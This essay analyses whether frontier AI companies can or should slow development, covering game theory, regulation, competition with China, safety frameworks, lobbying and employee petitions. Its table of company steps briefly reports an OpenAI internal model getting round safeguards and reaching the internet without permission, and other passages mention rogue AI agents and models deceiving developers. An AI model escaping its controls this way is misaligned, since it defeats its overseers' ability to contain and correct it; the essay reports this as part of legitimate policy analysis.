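AI researchers have reason to doubt that governments would regulate AI well. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, warned that most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up with AI. In June, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to greet another tree. Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021), in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, observed that laws on new technology tend to come after it has done harm or, worse, after a bad practice has become customary. They also expected very broad laws to burden small companies more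 than large ones.

Regulators who lack technical knowledge will struggle to write technical rules, but their ignorance matters less for the decision to slow down. The companies say that a lack of knowledge isn't what makes slowing down difficult for them, and Pachocki already knows that monitoring is inadequate. A regulator would contribute the power to make every company slow down at once, which it can use without knowing how to build a frontier model. Karpf makes a similar point about banks, where resident supervisors have influence because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines.

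In November, Amodei proposed that the US government should have the power to block public releases, as well as training or deployment inside a company. Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He expected officials to make contested judgement calls because the science of AI risk assessment is so immature. He still supported the power because he thought it was better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own activities for the public.

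That is a reasonable preference for decisions about speed, but it only works if the government wants to slow AI down when the danger is high. In September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that America could not pause. The critics' argument gives a reason to take the decision away from the companies, but it does not show that government officials would choose a safer pace.

### Company heads and the people who work for them

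Chief executives made many of the statements behind the second and third premises, and they are a small and divided part of the field. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, counted Satya Nadella of Microsoft among the supporters of Amodei's essay, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia had dissented two days before it appeared. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, took different sides. The Next Web reported that on the day Zhao signed the July letter, Zuckerberg said that tightly controlling AI would be "abandoning our values".

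A company may therefore race even if its leading scientists would prefer not to, so evidence about companies does not necessarily show what researchers would do if the choice were theirs. Strümke and colleagues built a case for self-governance on this difference between companies and researchers. In their main example, a developer discovers that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities and that fixing it would make the product perform worse. If the developer objects, the company can find someone else to do the work. The company, in turn, may lose customers to a less scrupulous competitor if it fixes the tool.

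They argued that the solution should begin with developers. If no developer anywhere would build the discriminatory tool, no company could gain an advantage by selling it. A binding professional code could bring this about, as they believed medical codes had, by protecting developers who refuse and making it unlikely that a colleague would build the tool instead. They still called law a necessary part of the solution.

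The proposal would work better against a discriminatory hiring tool than against the pace of research. A developer can recognise such a tool and refuse to build it, but excessive speed comes from thousands of ordinary improvements, few of which would break any code of conduct on their own. Nearly everyone would also have to refuse, because a company needs only enough willing people to finish the work, and AI systems are reducing the number it needs. Researchers may well be more cautious than their employers, but they don't yet have an effective way to act on that caution.

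### Why two companies race when both would rather not

A small numerical example helps test the claim that no company will slow down alone. Two companies, A and B, each decide whether to pace or race. The numbers below are each company's own rating of how good an outcome is for it, taking into account profit, market position and safety. A's number comes first.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
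| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If company B paces, company A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pacing and 2 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both companies race and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and in July Axios used the term to describe the AI companies' position.

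A promise does not help, because a company that has promised to pace can still get 4 by breaking its word. A penalty can help. Let some outside body fine any company that it catches racing. The expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the fine:

- Against a company that paces, racing brings 4 minus the expected penalty, compared with 3 for pacing.
- Against a company that races, racing brings 2 minus the expected penalty, compared with 1 for pacing.

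Without the penalty, racing is better than pacing by exactly 1 in both cases, so pacing dominates if the expected penalty is above 1. A fine of 5 with a one-in-ten chance of detection is too weak, because the expected penalty is 0.5. If inspectors raise the chance of detection to one in four, the expected penalty becomes 1.25 and both companies pace.

Each company then gets 3 instead of 2 and neither pays the fine, so both would vote for a rule that threatens to punish them. A company head can therefore sincerely ask for regulation while continuing to race, and the request alone doesn't show whether their conscience is good or bad.

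An industry body with inspectors and the power to punish could impose the fine instead of a government, and this would change the numbers in the same way. But companies can usually leave a voluntary body when it fines them, and competition law may stop them from creating one to limit how fast they work. The example supports the third premise for companies that have no such body, and the frontier AI companies have none now.

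### "They could just stop"

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, answered the July letter by writing, "It is their company. They could just stop." David Sacks, who had left his post as the White House's AI adviser and was chairing the President's council on science and technology, made a similar argument in September. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the companies they could "agree not to build it" if they did not want superintelligence. He also wanted them to stop seeking an antitrust waiver, which he said would let them form a cartel, and an approval process that would override product liability.

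With the numbers in the table, a company can stop racing but achieves little by doing so. If A drops out of a race with B, B keeps racing, and A's result falls from 2 to 1 while B's rises from 2 to 4.

The answer changes if a race between two companies is likely to end in disaster. Each company then gets 0 instead of 2 when both race, and the other numbers stay the same. Racing is still A's best reply to a company that paces, because A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. But against a company that races, A now gets 1 by pacing and 0 by racing, so its best reply is to slow down alone, which requires no law, treaty or waiver.

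Sinofsky and Sacks therefore have a stronger case the more seriously one takes the leaders' warnings. Pachocki called racing forward at all costs "absurd" for anyone who understands the stakes. A company head who agrees, and who thinks one company racing is much less dangerous than two, should slow down even if nobody else does.

Each company would prefer the other to be the one that paces. If A thinks B is equally likely to race or to pace, A expects 2 on average from either choice. If A thinks B will probably pace, A expects more from racing. Each company therefore has a reason to appear determined to race, but if both expect the other to pace, both will race and get 0.

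Stopping also has to make the world safer. If B alone could cause the disaster, A would get 0 even by pacing. B would have no reason to race if it understood this, but it may race anyway because it thinks the danger is exaggerated or trusts its own safety measures, and A can't protect itself from that by stopping.

The numbers also exclude harm to the public. Two companies might each value a race at 2 because they expect large profits, while most of the possible damage would fall on people who own no part of them. The companies would then still face the original dilemma, and their freedom to stop would be of little use to the public. The best reason to have outsiders set the limit is that a race could harm everyone else more than it harms the companies.

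Real companies can also slow down a little, which the example does not allow. In November Amodei committed Anthropic to experimenting with a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones. Lifland's group estimated that such a wait, kept up throughout the coming period of rapid AI-driven progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In the group's model, postponing one large training run by six weeks had an effect of only two or three days, though Lifland thought this somewhat too low. The third premise is too strong if it means that no company will do anything alone, but the steps taken so far are small compared with the slowdown the leaders say they want.

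Racing might also be less beneficial than the example assumes. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had set at least one frontier company, OpenAI, back by weeks to months. If such setbacks reduced the payoff for racing against a slower rival from 4 to less than 3, two companies that were both pacing would have no reason to start racing. Each would still need some assurance that the other would keep pacing, but they wouldn't need a fine to deter them from racing.

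Sacks did offer product liability as a penalty of his own. Courts would make companies pay for the harm their products cause, and the prospect of paying would discipline them. The European Union is moving in this direction. From 9 December 2026, it will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person will not have to prove that the maker was careless.

Liability works like the fine in the example when a court can trace the harm and the company can pay for it. One or both of these conditions may fail for the harms the leaders fear. Amodei wrote that a group of rogue AI agents might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, more than many companies could pay, and nobody could sue after a human extinction. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls liability a vital tool that is not enough on its own, and Amodei likewise wants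 regulation in addition to it. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes Sacks as saying of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic." His position makes more sense given that view, since someone who expects only ordinary accidents can reasonably leave them to the courts.

### A company outside the rules

The fine works in the example because it applies to both companies. It would not restrain a third company, C, that the inspectors could not reach. C represents Chinese developers in an objection that people have raised against every recent call to slow down. In July the economist Christian Catalini asked, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" In September Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

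C races, since nothing stops it. As long as A and B are ahead, they can pace and still get 3 each. Once C overtakes them, each gets only 1, as any company does when it paces against a racer. The fine would still keep them from racing, even though an open race, worth 2, would now be better for them. They would ask their government to drop the fine, and a government that feared C would probably agree.

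Amodei accepts much of this objection. In his September essay, he limited the slowdown in democracies to the size of the American lead because he thought a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world" (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). He argued that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run the risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and that even if they succeeded, they could dominate democracies militarily.

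If Chinese developers continue at full speed, American companies can delay their own progress by no more than the length of their lead before the Chinese catch up. Suppose the lead is nine months. At half speed, the Americans would make nine months' progress in eighteen months, while the Chinese made eighteen months' progress and caught up. The slowdown would have gained nine months. At three-quarters speed, it could last thirty-six months but would still gain only nine.

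In the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, Dan Wang estimated in November that the frontier American companies were six to nine months ahead. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety research. On Wang's estimate, the lead would cover at most nine months of that time.

This helps to explain why Amodei combined pacing with measures to hold China back. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that Amodei asked the US government not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. Such controls could lengthen the lead over China and so allow a longer slowdown. They could also make an agreement with China harder to reach, as the Chinese reaction showed.

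Parrack thinks the usual estimates measure the wrong lead, and looks instead at computing power. He put the American advantage at about nine to one, and Wang put it at about seven to one. Parrack estimated that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart and could do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. By these estimates, American companies could slow down, let the gap in models narrow and still match Chinese progress with part of their computers. They could use the rest for safety, or to run more AI systems than China can. Parrack considered ways this might fail, such as China pooling its computers when American companies could not, or export controls breaking down. He also warned that theft of American models could wipe out a lead overnight, which is a reason to use a slower period to improve security.

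The essay *America First* suggests that slowing the American companies would probably also slow openly available models elsewhere. If so, the American companies might keep their lead. The essay describes this as speculation.

Bauschard questioned the idea of a single lead, since one country might have the best model for mathematics while another has more robots in its factories. He argued that an advantage matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other. He also warned that a large American lead might frighten China into acting before the gap became permanent, for instance against Taiwan. Lifland accepts that the lead is short but draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Bessent's. He argued that making the danger very small would take many years of slower development, so the United States should pause as soon as possible to gain time and show China that it is serious about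 a deal.

Such a deal would bring C under the rules. Salib (2026) argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will refuse any agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to back its offer of a mutual deal with a threat. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* that slowing down at home requires a serious effort to secure Chinese restraint. Modest cooperation has begun. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

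The strength of the objection again depends on the consequences of a race. If a race among all three companies is worth 0, A and B should keep pacing even after C overtakes them, because that outcome is still worth 1. Bessent said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". Lifland gives more weight to the danger that neither country could control what it had built.

China's AI development is no reason to prefer self-governance to state regulation, because an American regulator has no more power over China than an American company does. But governments, unlike professional bodies, can negotiate treaties and control exports. If the safe pace depends on what China does, a code of conduct for AI researchers could not set it.

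### Asking for binding rules

The AI leaders' request for outside limits can be read both as a credit to them and as a reason for someone else to hold the power. Similarly, a guest who expects to drink too much may give the car keys to the host on arrival. This is responsible behaviour, but it would be odd for the guest to cite it at midnight as a reason to have the keys back.

Medicine offers a more hopeful precedent, because physicians came to govern themselves partly by asking the state for help. In the late nineteenth century, American medical societies pressed state legislatures to require a licence to practise medicine. The resulting laws strengthened the profession's control of its own work, partly because physicians sat on many of the boards that issued the licences.

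The comparison with medicine fits only some of what Amodei has asked for. Under his September plan for shared standards and speed limits, the industry would make the rules and the state would help uphold them, much as it did for medicine. Under his November proposal, government officials would decide whether to block a company's training runs. A company can responsibly ask for the government to have that power, but once the government has it, the industry no longer governs itself on which training runs go ahead.

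The physicians' licensing laws mainly kept other people out, such as untrained healers and rival schools of medicine. The AI leaders, by contrast, say they need a law because they cannot trust themselves to slow down while their competitors race. Medicine's history shows that a profession can ask for legal force without admitting that it is unfit to govern itself, but the AI leaders have made that admission.

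### Setting standards and setting the speed

The leaders have admitted only that competition prevents them from choosing a safe speed. The field could still be fit to set technical standards, such as how to isolate a dangerous test or detect a model that deceives its developers.

Companies have more incentive to isolate tests than to slow down. A good method for isolating tests protects the company that uses it, whatever its competitors do. If the method lowers a company's payoff by 0.2 but prevents accidents that would lower it by 1, the company should adopt it with or without a rule. In the original table, by contrast, slowing down lowers a company's payoff by 1 whatever its rival does.

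Competition can even spread good practices, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He wrote that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. Getting companies to copy each other's safety tests may do nothing to slow them down.

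A standard that takes time to meet also slows development. Amodei has proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and that a qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Lifland's group estimated that a mandatory wait of this length, starting in January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. AI researchers are well placed to say what a company should test during the wait and which results should worry it. But each day of waiting helps competitors that don't wait, so a company that can decide when its own wait ends still has the same incentive to race.

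## Whether the companies' conduct matches their warnings

A company head can sincerely ask for regulation and still race competitors, so the companies' products, promises and lobbying are better evidence of their motives than the request.

### What makes a warning credible

An action is good evidence of sincerity if a sincere company would be much more likely to take it than a company that uses safety talk as a strategy. Suppose an observer initially thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or strategic. If a sincere company would delay a valuable product 60% of the time and a strategic one only 20%, a delay should raise the observer's confidence in the company's sincerity from 50% to 75%. If both kinds of company would publish a warning 90% of the time, a warning should leave that confidence at 50%.

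A company's sacrifice is evidence that it believes its warnings when the sacrifice is large and avoidable. Keeping a promise is stronger evidence once the promise has become inconvenient. Lobbying is informative because few voters follow it. If a company publicly praises a rule but pays lobbyists to defeat it, the lobbying is the better guide to what the company wants.

A company can also fail these tests even if its leaders believe their own warnings, because they may still give in to competitive pressure. A broken promise therefore does not by itself prove bad faith.

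### Regulatory capture and "doom marketing"

David Sacks has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture several times. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports that in August 2026 Sacks accused Amodei of using fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, which would shut out start-ups and open-source developers. Sacks compared the regulator Amodei wants to the DMV, the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences.

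The charge rests on the fact that many compliance costs are the same for large and small companies. Anthropic's revenue in August was running at about $65 billion a year. If a rule cost each company $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend 0.03% of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with $100 million in annual revenue would spend 20%.

Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies whose revenue or training spending is below a set threshold, and others apply only to the most capable models. The start-up in the example would pay nothing to comply with such a rule until it neared the frontier, which is also when it would begin to threaten Anthropic. But a law meant to prevent catastrophic accidents has to cover a company at that point, regardless of who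 benefits.

Amodei's November proposals would let the government block Anthropic's own training runs. They would also make companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, which would most disadvantage whichever company had the best model. These proposals fit poorly with the idea that Anthropic wants only to protect its position, because a company with that aim would ask for rules it already met and resist any that restricted it more than its rivals. However, making the proposals does not disadvantage Anthropic until somebody tries to pass them into law.

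The second accusation is that the companies' warnings serve as marketing, because calling a model too dangerous to release implies that it is very capable, and investors pay for capability. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown, days after it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have long called such warnings "doom marketing".

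The investor Gavin Baker made nearly the opposite complaint, which Kahn also reports. He thought Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI and increasing opposition to new data centres. Amodei answered that the industry had lost the public's trust mainly by failing to deliver the benefits it had promised. If Baker is right, the theory that the warnings are marketing is weaker but not refuted, because they might still attract investors and researchers while repelling everyone else.

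Anthropic told investors in its IPO filing that its views on safety could hurt its business. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quotes the company's warning of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Companies can be sued over false statements in such filings, but they also list even unlikely risks to protect themselves, so the passage is weak evidence. It would be more useful to know whether people inside the companies describe the danger to each other the way their chief executives do in public.

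### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying he did not want to contribute to a race between OpenAI and Anthropic to build systems that might be impossible to control. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. His warning is hard to see as marketing because he gave up his job to make it.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then publicly supported him. Axios quotes Hubinger as saying that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He added that the company was not clearly on track to find one, though he believed it was trying its best. A company that relies on its reputation for safety gains little from such an admission, so the exchange is good evidence that at least some of the fear inside Anthropic is real.

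It also makes the company's behaviour harder to excuse, because Anthropic cannot claim to be unaware of a danger that its own senior staff describe so bluntly. Coxon and Hubinger agreed about the risk but drew different conclusions. Hubinger stayed, which makes sense if a cautious person can do more good inside the company than outside, but an employee who simply valued the salary and shares would also have stayed. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon spoke outside its San Francisco headquarters to more than 100 protesters calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement.

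### How a safety framework works

A safety framework turns a general worry into conditional promises. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company must have certain protections in place, and it will delay development or deployment until it does. The procedure usually has four steps:

1. The company names a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it.
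2. It tests its models for that ability during or after training.
3. If a model reaches the threshold, the company adds protections. These may include filters that block dangerous requests and stronger security for the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it.
4. If the protections are not ready, the company holds the model back.

The fourth step requires the greatest sacrifice, since a company can take the first three without losing any of its lead. Supporters of these frameworks also hoped that once several companies had adopted the same protections, legislators would find it easier to require them.

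In August 2026, OpenAI said that its then-unreleased Astra model posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under the company's own framework. Kahn reports that this finding and the Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI to monitor its models' written reasoning more thoroughly, isolate its tests better and examine the models' actions more closely. The company also paused parts of its training for two weeks after the break-in, and some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September.

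The framework seems to have changed what OpenAI did. But OpenAI wrote the risk categories, rated the model and decided when the new protections were good enough, and it can also rewrite the framework.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company promised to hold back models whose protections were not ready, whatever its competitors did. It removed that promise in February 2026. In version 3.0 of the policy, it introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out public goals that Anthropic grades itself against.

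Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the change to Time magazine by saying that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He presented the new policy as a renewed commitment to safety, arguing that the world is no safer if one company pauses while the others push ahead. According to Time, Anthropic retained a narrower promise to delay development if its leaders believed both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

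The newsletter article *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* accepts Kaplan's logic but criticises the result. It argues that Anthropic removed the one line that could have prevented a release and replaced it with a line that only documents the release. It also grants that Anthropic did not hide the change.

Kaplan's reasoning follows from the prisoner's dilemma, in which a company that slows down alone falls behind without stopping anyone else. Yet Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. The promise was useful because it would hold when competition made it hard to keep. If that difficulty is a good enough reason to withdraw the promise, the public should not have relied on it.

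Anthropic's behaviour in the following months was better than its new policy required. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's account of how the company handled Mythos, a family of models unusually good at finding security flaws. Anthropic first had these models in February 2026, the same month it gave up its promise to hold models back, but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards. In the meantime, it gave access only to a few partners in cyber defence.

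The company evidently still cared about danger, but it had decided to judge each case for itself, without a rule that outsiders could hold it to. This may lead to good decisions, but the public then depends on the judgement of whoever runs the company, just when that person has the most to lose by waiting.

### Scoring companies against their promises

In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more joined later. The companies agreed, among other things, to test models before release, protect the weights and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. Jennifer Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring guide and applied it to what the 16 companies had disclosed. They published the results in 2025 as *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

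The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored 0%.

A zero in this study means that a company had not shown publicly that it met the commitment. A company might guard its weights well but choose not to disclose how. The scores therefore measure how far outsiders can check the promises, not whether the companies kept them. None of the eight commitments involved slowing down, so even a perfect score would not show that a company was willing to do so.

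The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, assesses a broader range of conduct in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of eight outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers received a D or slightly lower. On existential safety, which includes plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, no company scored above a D.

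These grades depend on the panel's judgement, and the institute that chose the indicators also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The grades predate Anthropic's change of policy and the companies' conduct in 2026. But the low marks for existential safety are consistent with what Hubinger said about his own employer nine months later.

Companies also publish their own accounts. In July 2026 Anthropic updated a web page on how it was meeting its voluntary commitments, and noted that the frameworks it had joined overlapped considerably. Such a page is a convenient guide to what a company has promised, but the company is judging its own compliance.

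### What the companies did after the September essay

*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) and *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describe what Anthropic and OpenAI held back or changed between September and the end of November.

| Company | Step | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delayed training of its most powerful models | An internal model had got round safeguards and reached the internet without permission |
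| Anthropic | Postponed the main training of its next generation of models from November to January or later | To protect the weights better and improve alignment |
| Anthropic | Paused general release of new frontier models | Its filters against misuse needed improvement |
| Anthropic | Moved dozens of technical staff, with more than 100 others to follow | To strengthen alignment, security and safeguards |
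| Anthropic | Began a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | A first step towards a speed limit on self-improvement |

Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and it began working with embedded evaluators, as Amodei had promised in September.

OpenAI delayed its training after something went wrong, while Amodei said that no incident prompted Anthropic's delay. Delaying as a precaution is better evidence of restraint than delaying to fix a problem, because almost any company would stop to fix a system that had just escaped its controls. On the day Amodei published his November essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how intelligent AI should become.

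Google's conduct looks less like pacing. Demis Hassabis had called the direction of Amodei's September essay correct, but on 29 November Google DeepMind credited the latest leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement, the practice Amodei wants to limit.

Anthropic and OpenAI also kept releasing new models. By late November, customers could use OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic went ahead with its stock-market listing too, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*.

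Amodei called the six-week postponement "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced it. The rise does not prove that the delay cost Anthropic nothing, since other news may have moved the price. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, mentions rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption. But it is hard to count the delay as a heavy sacrifice when the owners' shares gained value on the day it was announced.

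The delay is also small compared with how fast Anthropic was progressing. METR, an independent evaluation group, estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Postponing one training run stops much less than all progress. But even if all progress stopped for six weeks of a year at that rate, Anthropic would make as much progress in the other 46 weeks as in 92 weeks at the old pace.

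Holding back Mythos probably cost more. Amodei wrote that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The decision was one of nine he listed in October as commercially costly and good for safety. Another was to make the safeguards against biological weapons so strict that biologists joke about them and rivals cite them to sell their own models.

Amodei chose the nine examples himself, and a fair test would also count the times Anthropic put its business first. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes accepts a disadvantage to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times outside pressure forces its decisions in ways that are not obvious. An observer can learn little about the company's motives from a forced decision, even if it was the right one.

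### Lobbying is harder to blame on competitors

Competition can explain why a sincere company drops a promise to pause, keeps releasing models and sells shares to pay for more computers, since each step helps it keep up with rivals. Competition is a much weaker excuse for opposing a law that would bind those rivals equally. The leaders say they cannot slow down alone, and a common rule would solve that problem.

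Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, made an accusation of this kind against OpenAI in September. He wrote that technology companies have a long history of "messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists and trade associations to do the opposite. As evidence, he cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Within days, Altman promised to admit outside evaluators and welcomed federal safety standards.

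OpenAI told Axios that it was working on safeguards that governments had not yet required, including a formal policy for reporting serious AI incidents to the public. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, said that the lack of such a policy was "the big issue" and that OpenAI was not the only company without one. This answer is candid, but it does not address whether OpenAI would accept independent oversight, since a company can report incidents voluntarily and still lobby against auditors it cannot dismiss.

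OpenAI might have a better defence, since a company can want one national audit rule and oppose a different rule in every state without contradicting itself. For that defence to hold, OpenAI would need to support a national rule at least as strict as the state rules it opposed. If it opposes strict audits wherever they are proposed, competitive pressure is no longer a good explanation for its opposition.

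Anthropic has faced similar criticism. Lansing (2026) points out in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that the company opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed SB 53, a far weaker law. This slightly overstates the contrast, because after legislators amended SB 1047, Amodei told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

In June 2026 Amodei wrote that measures such as transparency laws were not enough but had "felt like all that was possible". That is a reasonable account of 2025, after a stronger California bill had been vetoed. It is less convincing for the summer of 2024, when Anthropic was asking for changes to that bill, which the legislature later passed.

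The dispute resumed in October 2026, after Anthropic's draft AI safety bill leaked. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI wrote that the company's response to the criticism was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. Amodei answered with his list of nine decisions and conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of Calvin's points better.

### The November statement on Anthropic

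The broadest attack on Anthropic came on 18 November, the day before its shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, said that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accused the company of racing to build the self-improving AI that it warns about, and of using its safety branding to win over investors, employees and the public. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

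The signers included safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible. Judea Pearl, who won computing's Turing Award, and Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, the AI field's scholarly society, both signed. Many others were mathematicians, lawyers or novelists, so the statement was only partly a verdict by Anthropic's peers. It was still about as close as the field has come to publicly censuring one of its leading companies. A medical board that reached such a verdict could withdraw a licence, but the signers had no comparable power, and Anthropic completed the largest share offering on record the next day.

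The Center made three more specific charges, which Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, sets out. They differ in what they would show if true:

- **Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February.** This is true, and competition explains it fairly well. The statement's claim that the company did so "quietly" is unfair, since Kaplan discussed the change with a national magazine.
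- **Anthropic warns the public about recursive self-improvement and presents it to investors as a core advantage.** Both descriptions could be accurate, because a technology can be profitable and dangerous. It would be bad faith if Anthropic played down to investors the dangers that it described to everyone else.
- **Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.** This is potentially the most damaging charge, because those bills could have restrained its competitors too. Its force depends on whether the company was trying to repair badly drafted clauses or to remove the ones that would have restricted it.

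Sacks and the Center both accuse Anthropic of using regulation to serve itself, but Sacks thinks the company wants heavy rules in order to burden others, while the Center objects that it has worked to lighten them. A company could do both by supporting strict rules for its rivals and lenient ones for itself. To prove that Anthropic did this, a critic would have to compare the clauses it supported with those it tried to remove, and show who would have borne the burden of each.

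Nolan presents the waiting period in Amodei's essay of 30 November as an attempt to address some of the safety community's concerns. Amodei proposed a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted 14 days for itself. One would expect this difference from a company that sincerely wants a rule and fears falling behind competitors without it, but a company that wanted credit for a gesture that demanded little of it might also have chosen 14 days.

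Congress may soon provide a better test. Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions on AI are growing as the balance of power in Washington shifts. If a legislator introduces a bill that gives the government the power over training runs that Amodei wants it to have, Anthropic's lobbyists will have to support that provision, stay silent or try to have it removed.

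## Whether the leaders speak for the field

No AI researcher elected Dario Amodei or Sam Altman. Each can tell his own employees to slow down, but that authority comes from employment contracts and doesn't extend beyond his company. A researcher at Meta or at a university has no duty to follow a post by either of them. By contrast, when the elected president of a medical association promises that physicians will report dangerous colleagues, the members can vote the president out, and the association can discipline anyone who ignores the promise.

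A company can hold back a model without its engineers' agreement, but a professional code depends much more on consent, because members have to report violations, sit on disciplinary panels and refuse work that the code forbids. Few will do that for a rule they think pointless. So if the leaders want the profession to restrain itself, it matters whether other researchers share their alarm, or at least accept their right to set the rules. Nobody has held a vote, so the evidence comes from a large petition and several surveys.

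### The signatures on "Pacing the Frontier"

The signers of the petition *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to help develop tools for pacing AI. On its first day, 28 July 2026, the petition had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. That evening the AI researcher Andrew Trask divided a slightly later count by the number of staff that LinkedIn showed for three of the companies. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, shared the results in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

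| Employer | Signers in the first list | Share of that list | Signers in Trask's count | Staff on LinkedIn | Signers as a share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | not counted | not counted | not counted |

The figures don't show that nine in ten of Anthropic's researchers disagree with their chief executive, partly because they cover all staff. LinkedIn's totals include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, and the signers include an Anthropic recruiter, a labour economist at OpenAI and a content producer at Meta. Mowshowitz read the denominator of the Google figure as the staff of Google DeepMind, but the signers include a security officer at Google Cloud, so Trask seems to have counted some people as signers without counting them as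 staff.

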